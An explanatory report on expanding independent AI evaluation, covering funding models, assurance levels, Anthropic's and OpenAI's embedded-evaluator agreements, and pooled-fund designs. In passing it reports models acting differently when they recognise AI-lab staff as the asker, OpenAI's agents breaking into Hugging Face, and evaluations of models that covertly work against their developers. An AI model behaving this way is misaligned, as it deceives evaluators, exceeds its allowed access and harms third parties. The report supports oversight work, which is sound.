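# Ways to expand independent AI evaluation: philanthropy, venture capital, insurance, procurement and government licensing

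## What independent AI evaluation is and why there is too little of it

Independent AI evaluation is the testing and auditing of AI systems and their developers by organisations that those developers do not own or control. Non-profits such as METR and Apollo Research do some of this work, as do security firms, university groups and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Much of it concerns a few frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

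The field is small compared with what people now expect of it. Several US states have laws that provide for outside assessors, and many developers promise third-party testing in their own safety policies. A shortage of assessors can weaken a rule. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to obtain independent external evaluations only to the extent that they can find qualified assessors. Philanthropic grants, venture capital, insurance, procurement rules and government licensing are all in use or under discussion as ways to enlarge the field. All five are held back because evaluation needs several scarce things at once and money buys only some of them.

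### Evaluation, audit, certification and accreditation

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that might help someone break into computer networks. To evaluate the model, a team gives it hacking tasks, such as writing working exploit code, and records how often it succeeds. The result holds only for the conditions of the test. Brundage and colleagues give a sample conclusion in which evaluators with three weeks of remote access found no evidence that a system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks, which is well short of finding that it cannot.

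An audit checks a company's claims and practices against a stated standard, using non-public information. Suppose a developer promises in its safety policy not to release any model above a certain level of hacking skill without specified safeguards. The auditor reads internal test logs and release records, interviews the people who approved the release, and reports whether the company kept its promise. A company with a weak policy can pass an audit even when an evaluation finds its model dangerous. A company can also fail an audit because it skipped its own release checks, even if its model is harmless.

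Certification is a formal statement that a product or organisation meets a published standard. Organisations have for years been certified against information security standards such as ISO 27001. Nobody can yet issue a comparable certificate for the cyberattack question, because AI evaluation has no generally accepted criteria detailed enough to certify against.

In accreditation, an outside authority examines the auditing firm and recognises it as competent and impartial. The accreditor in this example checks whether the firm employs people who can judge hacking tests and whether it depends on the developer for its income, but does not examine the model itself.

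An AI evaluator needs more than separate ownership to be independent. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) require that evaluators can use their own judgement on methods and findings, and can publish without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies their computers and data. They also require that evaluators can run and repeat the tests and keep the work going over time.

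Plenty of outside work would fail that test, and some of it has other aims. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, says third parties can confirm a developer's own results, examine the same safety claim with different methods, or supplement the developer's staff in a specialist field or a busy period. Supplementary work is useful to the developer, but an increase in it is weak evidence that anyone has checked the developer's claims.

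### What evaluation capacity is made of

Evaluation capacity is the amount of competent independent evaluation that the field can do in a year. It depends on skilled staff, money, computing power, valid methods, access and legal protection. More of one does little to make up for a shortage of another, so the scarcest tends to set the limit.

Brundage and colleagues estimate that dedicated safety evaluation of frontier AI employs "only a few hundred full-time employees". They used public information on the main organisations: roughly 21 to 50 people at METR, 15 to 20 at Apollo Research, over 100 technical staff at UK AISI, and substantially fewer resources at CAISI. The estimate is rough and excludes the much larger field of conventional security testing. It also predates the commercial activity of late 2026, when Anthropic worked with the consultancy Accenture to spin out a full evaluation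 practice, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). The headcount may still overstate the field's capacity, because an audit needs a range of skills. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team must have the same roles as the development team, as Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026).

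Outside evaluators generally have a fraction of the staff and computing power that developers' internal teams have. Philanthropy has filled part of this funding gap, but Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes that support as unpredictable and insufficient.

Valid methods are scarce partly because the science is young. Evaluators use different threat models and scoring rules, which makes their results hard to compare. The worst behaviour a team provokes is also only a lower bound on the worst the model could do. A newer difficulty is that models' answers can vary with who seems to be asking. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, kept the tasks constant and varied the identity they presented to the model, Krywko reports. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to apparent employees of AI labs. Older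 models sometimes revealed in their visible reasoning that they had recognised the person. Newer ones no longer do, which makes the effect harder to spot.

Evaluators can have different degrees of access to a model. With black-box access, they send queries and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as its intermediate reasoning, and white-box access includes the weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. Many questions also require other material, such as training data, incident reports, records of release decisions, or a version of the model without its safeguards. Most evaluators get black-box access, and those who see a model before launch often have days or a few weeks to test it. Brundage and colleagues list other obstacles, including very low query limits, mid-test updates that invalidate earlier results, and providers that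 silently substitute weaker versions of a model under heavy load. Most third-party evaluations have also had no access to developers' live internal systems, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). That may begin to change, since Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to host embedded evaluators with some of an employee's access.

Legal protection matters because evaluators often have to do what a developer's terms of service forbid. A researcher who tries to defeat a model's safeguards risks a suspended account or a lawsuit. A company might also sue an auditor over an honest report that hurts its share price. Audit firms have far less capital than developers, so they may sensibly turn down the highest-risk systems, where outside scrutiny would be most useful. Brundage and colleagues propose legal safe harbours for good-faith work by evaluators who follow recognised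 practice.

More money relieves the shortage of computing power almost at once and the shortage of trained staff after a delay. It does not directly buy access, because the developer decides who may examine the system and on what terms. Adan and colleagues call this a control gap, as opposed to a capacity gap. They studied twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and found that evaluators who had authority over the design of a test, but not over the computers, data, funding and models it ran on, never achieved more than partial independence. Poverty does not seem to fully explain this pattern. In three joint exercises among government AI safety institutes, most of them from high-income countries, the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute moved from labelling data to designing tasks but had no documented role in running a model. Twelve projects,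 studied through documents, are a small base for a general rule, but the mechanism is not specific to Africa, since a well-funded evaluator in London is in a similar position if the developer can cut off its access.

Money can improve evaluation methods more readily than it can secure access, but success is not guaranteed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko about the problem of models that adapt to their questioner: "We don't really know how to solve it as a field." Research funding may also help with access indirectly, by lowering the risk to developers of granting it. OpenMined, a non-profit, has tried out software with Anthropic and UK AISI that lets each side keep its secrets during a test, but so far only on small systems that are not in commercial use.

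### Who evaluates frontier models now

Developers publish a system card with a new model to report its tests and known risks, and these cards give some idea of who does the testing. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a preliminary mapping of the field, traced every evaluation in 75 public system cards for frontier models to its evaluator and that evaluator's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations internally, leaving about 166 for everyone else. The same outside evaluators recur across developers, and some take money from developers whose models they help evaluate. Their funding comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources and is significantly more concentrated than random allocation would produce.

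The mapping covers only what evaluators and funders disclose. Some system cards mention outside testers without naming them, which Brundage and colleagues say is frequent at Google DeepMind, so the full network could look different. A count of evaluations also doesn't measure depth, since a quick benchmark run and a month of adversarial testing could each count once. The 68% figure doesn't by itself show a failure, because developers ought to test their own models heavily, and outsiders with a third of the evaluations could do a great deal if they examined the most important claims. The overlap among funders is more worrying, because several evaluators could lose funding at once if one funder changed its mind.

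Even developers' own evaluation is thin on social impacts such as bias, privacy and environmental cost. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* compared 186 developer release reports with 248 third-party sources and drew on interviews with developers. It found that developers' own reporting was sparse and often superficial, and that their reporting on environmental impact was in decline.

### How much an audit can establish

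The number of evaluations does not show how far anyone should rely on them. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in work led by AVERI, a non-profit institute that promotes frontier AI auditing. The levels differ in how much an auditor sees, and therefore in which errors or deceptions the audit could still miss.

| Level | Time and access | Can detect | Can miss | Rough cost | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
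|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box queries to several versions, a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and paperwork | Abilities that need skilled prompting; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Achievable; early pilots done |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, internal records, staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas sampled | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
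| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access, authority to examine any decision | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Tampered monitoring; collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

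Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They attach "very high uncertainty" to the costs, and their dates for the two upper levels assume large investments soon. Some co-authors work at organisations that perform audits or would use them, so they have an interest in a larger market. Brundage and colleagues still acknowledge the weakness of current practice, noting that an AAL-1 auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value.

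Price seems to be a minor obstacle at the lower levels. The AVERI-led work compares the safety policies of seven developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Auditing each of them once a year at AAL-2 would start at about $7 million in total, while UK AISI alone receives £66 million a year. Brundage and colleagues think evaluators could probably provide broad coverage at the lower levels if developers asked for it. They could not do so at the highest levels, the only ones that would satisfy someone who suspects the developer of lying. So lower-level audits are scarce mostly because too few developers are willing to have them, while audits at the highest levels are also held back by a lack of methods and access.

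### Why a market may supply too little

A hospital that wants to use an AI model cannot see how safe it is, and even months of use may not reveal this, because rare failures may not happen in that time. Economists call such a product a credence good. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to AI capabilities, for which buyers rely on scores from benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) as a stand-in. The hospital also struggles to judge the evaluation itself, because a careful report and a careless one can look alike to a non-specialist, and there is no agreed standard for telling them apart. An evaluator who spends three months on a model will therefore struggle to charge much more than one who spends three days. Developers face a related problem called adverse selection, in which those who pay for careful safety work compete with careless ones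 who make similar claims at lower cost.

Better tests alone may not fix this. Dave and colleagues simulated a market with six model providers and 51 groups of consumers, and compared public benchmarks with ones whose contents the evaluator kept private. Keeping the contents private narrowed the gap between scores and consumer satisfaction on most benchmarks, but widened it on a few. The simulation is highly simplified, and they present it as a source of hypotheses.

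Now suppose that an evaluator does produce a trustworthy result. Many of the people who benefit from it will not have paid. Once a finding is public, competitors, regulators and ordinary users can all rely on it, and none of them uses it up. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, set the argument out formally for benchmarks. They write a model's published score as

*s = q + ξ + ε/B*

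where *q* is the model's true quality, *ξ* is systematic bias (from test questions that leaked into the training data, for example), *ε* is random error and *B* is the validity of the benchmark. For a given true quality, the variance of the score is Var(*ξ*) + *σ*²/*B*², with *σ*² the variance of the random error. Scores therefore become noisier as validity falls. Validity falls as models improve, because a question distinguishes between strong models only while its difficulty is close to what they can just manage. Replacement questions need scarce experts, and Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of writing them rises ever more steeply with difficulty.

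Let *V(B)* be the social value of a valid benchmark and *C(I)* the cost of investing an amount *I* in it. The socially optimal investment maximises *V(B) − C(I)*. A private producer captures only a fraction *α* of the value, so it maximises *αV(B) − C(I)* and invests less. For example, suppose validity equals investment, value grows as the logarithm of validity, and cost is half the square of investment. A producer who captures a quarter of the value then invests half the social optimum.

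The result follows almost directly from the assumption that *α* is less than one, and the model includes no estimate of how much less. A bank that commissions a private test of its own customer-service chatbot keeps nearly all of the benefit, so it has good reason to pay. The argument is strongest for shared methods and for published findings about models that millions of people use.

A buyer or group of buyers might get round both problems by paying for a good evaluation directly, but developers' control of access prevents much of this. Kalkar and colleagues describe how frontier companies largely decide what outsiders assess, who does it, who pays and what becomes public. A hospital group can pay to test the product on sale, but it cannot order an inspection of training records. Evaluators who will need access to the next model also have a reason to soften their findings on this one, even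 if the developer pays them nothing.

Underwriters Laboratories, an American product-testing organisation, shows that companies will pay for voluntary certification when people avoid goods that lack it. Audited AI developers could win cautious customers in the same way, but only if customers insist on audits and developers need those customers. Safe Superintelligence, one frontier developer, does not make outside customers a priority. Some uses of AI also don't need an outside check. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of one model that both drafts emails and screens job applicants, where only the screening may warrant independent evaluation. The important shortage is in independent evaluation of high-stakes uses and of claims that only an insider can check.

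*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) compares four groups that can build the tests: governments, contractors, grant-funded groups and the developers themselves. It also recommends accreditation, and brokers to connect evaluators with companies. The five approaches in the table differ in whether they pay for evaluations or create customers for them, and in how much they can do about access.

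| Approach | Adds demand, supply or both | Who decides | Effect on access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Supply: grants pay for staff, methods and computing power | Foundations and individual donors | Little direct effect |
| Venture capital | Supply: investment builds firms, which must then find customers | Investors, and later the firms' customers | Each firm negotiates its own |
| Insurance | Mainly demand: cover or its price can depend on an evaluation | Insurers' underwriters, who decide what to cover and on what terms | Insurers can bargain for it |
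| Procurement | Demand: a buyer requires an evaluation before signing | Government and corporate buyers | Large buyers can bargain for it |
| Government licensing and mandates | Both: a licence identifies qualified evaluators, and a mandate obliges developers to use them | Legislatures and regulators | Law can compel it |

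## Who pays the evaluator and who chooses it

A developer can choose an outside evaluator, pay for its work, decide what it sees, and control what it publishes. Much of the public argument is about payment, but a developer can give up one of these powers and keep the other three.

British financial regulators can already require a firm to pay for a review by someone it did not choose. The Financial Conduct Authority can order an independent "skilled person" review of a firm. Either the regulator or the firm appoints the reviewer, as Kalkar and colleagues describe, and the firm pays in both cases.

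An evaluator that takes no money from a developer can still depend on it for access. METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, although developers give it access to their models and tokens (units of model use). After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit investigated. OpenAI did not pay them, but it decided how long they could spend on site. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had two days on site at first and six in total after later visits. They had so much material to cover that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement and reliability they considered significantly worse than those of human researchers.

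Even a public auditor that the developer neither chose nor paid can lack evidence. Kalkar and colleagues describe a case in which Michigan's Auditor General asked for data on an algorithmic system at the state's unemployment insurance agency. The agency relied on an outside supplier, FAST Enterprises, to answer such requests. The Auditor General did not receive credible, complete and timely data, which impeded later audits.

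### Anthropic's arrangements with Accenture and METR

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company. Six days later Anthropic announced that Accenture would supply some of them through Faculty, its specialist AI business. Faculty's work includes attacking models to expose flaws (red-teaming), testing safeguards, and assessing whether models behave as their developers intend (alignment). Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) promised access comparable to an employee's and acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

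Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. The two sums are not a $2 billion budget for independent evaluation, because they are only expectations and the companies describe their purpose differently. Anthropic refers to building capacity in this area, while Accenture refers to investment in AI safety, a much broader category.

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic defended this as an interim measure, given the urgency of the work, and said the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. The partnership is non-exclusive, as The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reported, so Accenture can work for other developers and Anthropic can bring in other evaluators.

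The fee may matter less than the companies' other business. Anthropic (2025) had announced nine months earlier that the two were forming an Accenture Anthropic Business Group, and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude, Anthropic's family of models. An evaluator at Faculty who finds a serious fault in Claude is therefore criticising a product that the parent company has built a consulting practice around. Accenture had revenue of about $70 billion in its 2025 financial year. Even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture in equal yearly parts, each part would be about 0.3% of that revenue. Accenture could easily afford to lose the evaluation contract, though losing it might matter more to the team that does the work.

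In October Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of its own risk-assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic worries that architectural details could leak because the evaluators may also work for its competitors. It says it will generally try to share those details, after internal approval, when an assessment needs them. The six work apart from METR's other staff. Colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see their work, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

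Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories that the two sides set in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the missing information. Without such a statement, readers cannot tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or suppresses a finding.

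These terms followed a dispute. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open. To judge a model's risks, an evaluator may need information that the company considers crucial intellectual property.

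Few evaluators have METR's terms. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute. The top tier adds employee-like access, and METR was its only member in October. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, was in the lowest tier and reviewed the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

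Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists four conditions that Anthropic has set out for evaluating frontier models: expertise, economic and operational independence, sufficient access, and freedom to publish without prior restriction. SecureBio's terms do not meet the last condition. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review.

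Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside the largest banks, but acknowledges that the parallel is imperfect. Banks can't choose or dismiss their examiners, whereas Anthropic chose METR, and METR has no comparable regulator to support it in a dispute with the company. Some critics, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, also question METR's independence, citing its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives.

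### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, matched Amodei's pledge in September. In October OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this and said the three had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information.

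On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under September's voluntary White House accord. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, outsiders may see model checkpoints (versions saved at different stages of training), source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documents, and may talk to the staff responsible, depending on the assessment.

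Apollo has the most detailed terms. A team of six will work within OpenAI for four months and examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. It will test four claims:

- that training did not reward such subversion;
- that strong tests do not bring it out;
- that models have not attempted it during internal use;
- that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

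Apollo will publish two reports that include a list of the questions it could not assess. Under the conditions quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

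Another condition covers what employees tell the team. If an engineer mentioned that someone had switched off a monitoring system for a week, Apollo could not publish this based on that conversation alone. It would need OpenAI to confirm the fact in a formal statement, or it would have to establish the fact independently, for example from system logs. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could publish the refusal and explain how it limits the report. The rule protects OpenAI from rumour and misunderstanding. It also gives the company advance notice of any lead that Apollo cannot confirm by itself.

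METR's initial assessment covers misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities and designs its own searches and experiments. OpenAI acknowledges that the assessment is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR proposed in October. The two organisations have preliminarily agreed on a wider assessment of OpenAI's monitoring but have not yet settled its scope.

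Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and a second assessment of about eight weeks is planned for early 2027. Goodfire will analyse models' internals during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use the results to improve safety. Goodfire's work resembles the supplementary work that the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes from checking a developer's claims. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. A sale would have ended Goodfire's independence.

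In each arrangement in the table, the developer decided whom to invite.

| Evaluator and developer | Who pays | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Comparable to an employee's, as promised in September; still more limited than METR's in October | More limited than METR's in October |
| METR at Anthropic | METR, from its own funds | Roughly that of internal risk teams, without customer data, privileged information or architecture | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute in public |
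| SecureBio at Anthropic | No fee reported | One chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo at OpenAI | No fee reported | Selected models, training data and records; pre-approved staff | Two reports, subject to redactions and rules on staff conversations |
| METR at OpenAI | METR takes no payment for risk assessments | One large training run | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
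| Transluce at OpenAI | No fee reported | Selected models, alignment tests, documents and researchers | No public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | No fee reported | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Many AI safety researchers said the agreements fell short of the employee-like access Altman had promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained of narrow scopes and said only two of the four evaluators seemed free to talk to employees. None of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an OpenAI employee who lacks prior approval contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Korbak, who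 had been OpenAI's technical contact for two evaluators in the Hugging Face investigation, said the company had overpromised in September and wanted to abandon the promise quietly.

Some of the critics have reasons to be hostile to OpenAI. The company had just dismissed Korbak. Mother Jones, which reported that OpenAI often approves the individual members of an assessment team, discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI. But the central complaint follows from terms that OpenAI and Apollo published themselves, so it does not depend on the critics' credibility.

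OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its outside assurance work, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. That seems fair, since most outside evaluators see far less than unreleased checkpoints and training records. Even thezvi, who considers Altman's pledge broken, welcomes the work and the choice of evaluators. But none of the four evaluations OpenAI has agreed to is an audit of the company, and his most important objection is that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

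### Proposed minimum conditions for independence

On the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, called in an open letter for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times reported their three minimum conditions: frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant business with them, and it should accept no payment or reward that depends on its findings.

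Accenture seems to fail the condition on other business because it has built a consulting practice around Claude. A fixed fee from Anthropic would pass. These three conditions also let the developer choose its evaluator, so the evaluator is still under pressure to keep the developer's goodwill.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has published minimum operating conditions for third-party evaluations, covering independence, access and transparency. METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Apollo's terms at OpenAI meet the proposal for openness better than the proposal for private interviews.

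Kalkar and colleagues also endorse a recommendation by Stosz and colleagues (2025) that nobody should evaluate a company in which they or an immediate family member directly hold shares. They would also stop evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate, because an evaluator that helped fix a model's safeguards would later be judging its own work. Under this rule, Goodfire could debug OpenAI's training runs or assess them independently, but not both.

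### Credit ratings and the problem of shopping around

In an issuer-pays arrangement, a company chooses and pays whoever assesses it. Credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis are the usual cautionary example. Banks bundled mortgages into securities and paid rating agencies to grade them. A bank that did not get the top AAA grade from one agency could go to another, according to Kalkar and colleagues. Agencies gave top grades to securities backed by risky subprime mortgages, and investors relied on those grades until the housing market collapsed. The US government had officially designated these agencies, but that did not protect investors from the incentives this arrangement created.

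Shopping around can mislead buyers even when every assessor is honest. Suppose a model is unsafe, and each competent evaluator has a probability *p* of mistakenly passing it. If the developer can consult *n* evaluators whose errors are independent, and publishes only a favourable result, its chance of obtaining at least one pass is

1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*

If *p* = 0.2, a single evaluator passes the unsafe model 20% of the time. A developer that can try three evaluators gets a pass about 49% of the time, even if nobody lies. If evaluators notice that lenient firms win more contracts, *p* may also rise. An outside body that assigned one evaluator and published the result would bring the chance back down to 20%. Requiring developers to disclose every evaluation they commission would do the same, as long as evaluators did not become more lenient.

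The credit rating agencies' failure is weaker evidence that payment biases evaluators than people often suppose. The agencies could have misjudged the housing market even if someone else had paid them, so we can't tell from the history alone whether bad incentives or bad forecasts were to blame. AI developers also have fewer evaluators to choose from. For now, they have less need to replace a strict evaluator with a lenient one, because they can instead narrow the question or limit the evaluator's access.

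### The Gujarat pollution-audit experiment

Better evidence comes from a two-year field experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The state required certain plants to submit pollution audits by private auditors, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The paper reports that this system was largely corrupt, with auditors systematically reporting emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was typically higher.

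The researchers randomly assigned plants to either the existing system or a reformed one. Plants in the reformed system could no longer choose their auditors. Instead, the researchers randomly assigned them auditors, who received a set fee from a central pool. Other technical staff then repeated the measurements at a sample of plants, so an auditor who invented a reading ran a real risk of being caught.

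Auditors under the reformed system falsely reported a substantially smaller share of plants as compliant. The plants then reduced their pollution, which is the more impressive result because more honest audits don't guarantee cleaner plants. Presumably the plants cleaned up because they could no longer count on a false report to hide them from the regulator.

Because plants were assigned at random, the comparison gives good evidence that the package as a whole caused the improvement. It cannot show how much each part contributed, since the same plants received randomly assigned auditors, central payment and repeat checks together. The threat of a repeat check may have caused most of the improvement, and might have made auditors honest even if the plants had still paid them, or the checks might have achieved little if auditors had still needed the plants' goodwill. To find out, researchers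 would need further groups of plants that received only some of the changes.

Most proposals for AI evaluation copy the central payment, but fewer include systematic repeat checks, which are also harder to arrange for AI. A second technician can measure the same chimney against the same legal limit, but two competent teams can get different results from the same model because they prompt it differently. A repeat check also requires the same model version and the same access, both of which the developer controls. The experiment therefore supports pooled funding combined with real checks on the evaluator, and is much weaker evidence for pooled funding alone.

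### How a pooled fund would work

A pooled fund collects money from many companies and pays evaluators through an administrator that none of those companies controls. Kalkar and colleagues give the most complete design. It is for independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are private bodies that a government licenses or designates to verify AI systems. In one of their examples, an education company has built an AI tutor for schools on a frontier developer's model.

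First, a law would require companies to pay in advance. Fees would depend on the expected workload, including how complex the assessment is and how much access it needs, with a sliding scale so that the education company pays less than the frontier developer. American drug companies have similarly paid fees towards the government's review of their products since 1992, and listed companies pay towards the oversight of their auditors. A publicly accountable body would approve the fund's budget, and outside accountants would check its books every year.

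The administrator would divide the money into five accounts. The largest would pay for ordinary evaluations. Another would be a protected reserve for repeat tests and incident response, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators could block its use. This reserve is the part of the design most similar to Gujarat's repeat checks. The other three accounts would cover shared methods and new evaluators, public reporting, and the fund's running costs.

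Next, evaluators bid for the work on the tutor. Each submits a plan that states the question, the exact version of the system, the people it affects, the methods, and the evidence the evaluator will need. A committee whose members serve fixed terms first rejects bids from evaluators that lack the necessary competence or security, then compares prices among the rest. If several evaluators qualify, the committee rotates the work or holds a competition. The education company can object to an evaluator that has a documented conflict of interest or lacks a qualification, but it cannot pick a replacement.

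The evaluator then asks for evidence, some of which only the frontier developer has. If the developer refuses a request, it must propose an alternative, and an arbitration authority makes a binding decision. If gaps remain, the evaluator can report that it had insufficient evidence, so the developer cannot pass by withholding documents. Without something like this, a pooled fund would stop the developer from choosing and paying its evaluator, but the developer would still control the evaluator's access to evidence.

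The evaluator is paid at milestones, such as when it finishes collecting data and when it delivers the final assessment. It earns the same whether the tutor passes or fails, and gets no bonus for finding more faults. An oversight body later reviews a sample of evaluations, and the results affect who gets future work.

Under this design, the evaluated company and the oversight body receive the full report, and the public gets a structured statement of the scope, the overall result and its limits. Companies cannot suppress findings, but outsiders would see less of the reasoning than METR can publish about Anthropic, so the public may have trouble noticing if the overseers are weak.

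### Three proposals compared

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, instead proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, assign them to audits, and help new firms enter the market (*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)*, 2026). Companies would finance it through opt-in fees.

The AI Assessment Fund, which Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed in Tech Policy Press, needs no new law. The Frontier Model Forum would bring the founding members together and provide the initial money, and an independent non-profit would run the fund. Evaluators would have to rotate away from each company after a set period, and could report interference through a protected channel.

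| Proposal | Who contributes | Who decides which evaluators qualify | Who assigns them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse | Companies that opt in | The clearinghouse, under direct government oversight | The clearinghouse |
| IVO fund administrator (Kalkar and colleagues) | Companies, by law | A separate designation and oversight body | A committee that the administrator engages |
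| AI Assessment Fund | Frontier developers, voluntarily, with possible donations | The fund at first, and later accreditation bodies | The fund |

The main difference between voluntary and compulsory schemes is whether companies can leave. A developer that expects a bad report has the most reason to stay out of a voluntary scheme, so the scheme may examine the careful companies and miss the reckless ones. Companies that join also keep some power over the scheme, as Meta does over its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on user content. Meta paid an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust that holds the board members' contracts, so it cannot simply dismiss someone who rules against it. But the board depends on further payments into the trust, which Meta controls.

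A compulsory fund avoids this problem, but it requires legislation and, as Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge, several institutions that do not exist yet. A voluntary fund could start much sooner and might be a reasonable first step if contributors committed money for several years and could not attach conditions to it.

### Objections on cost, capture and expertise

The sums look small for companies of this size. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital expenditure on general-purpose AI. They cite spending of $19 billion to $100 billion for the top companies, so each would contribute between $9.5 million and $50 million. An audit at the moderate level of assurance that Brundage and colleagues describe costs $1 million or more, so even the smallest contribution would pay for several.

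However, capital expenditure may be a poor basis for the fee. A developer that rents its computers from a cloud company might record little capital expenditure, leaving the cloud company to pay for risks it did not create. Fees based on the work each evaluation requires, as in the IVO design, avoid this problem but are harder to predict.

Delay could be a bigger problem than the fee. Leading developers release models about every two months on average, according to Kalkar and colleagues. A fund that invited bids, compared plans and settled objections for every release could use up much of that time before testing began. It could reduce the delay by assigning an evaluator to a family of models for a year or two, which would also give the evaluator time to learn the systems. But the evaluator and the developer may grow closer as the assignment goes on.

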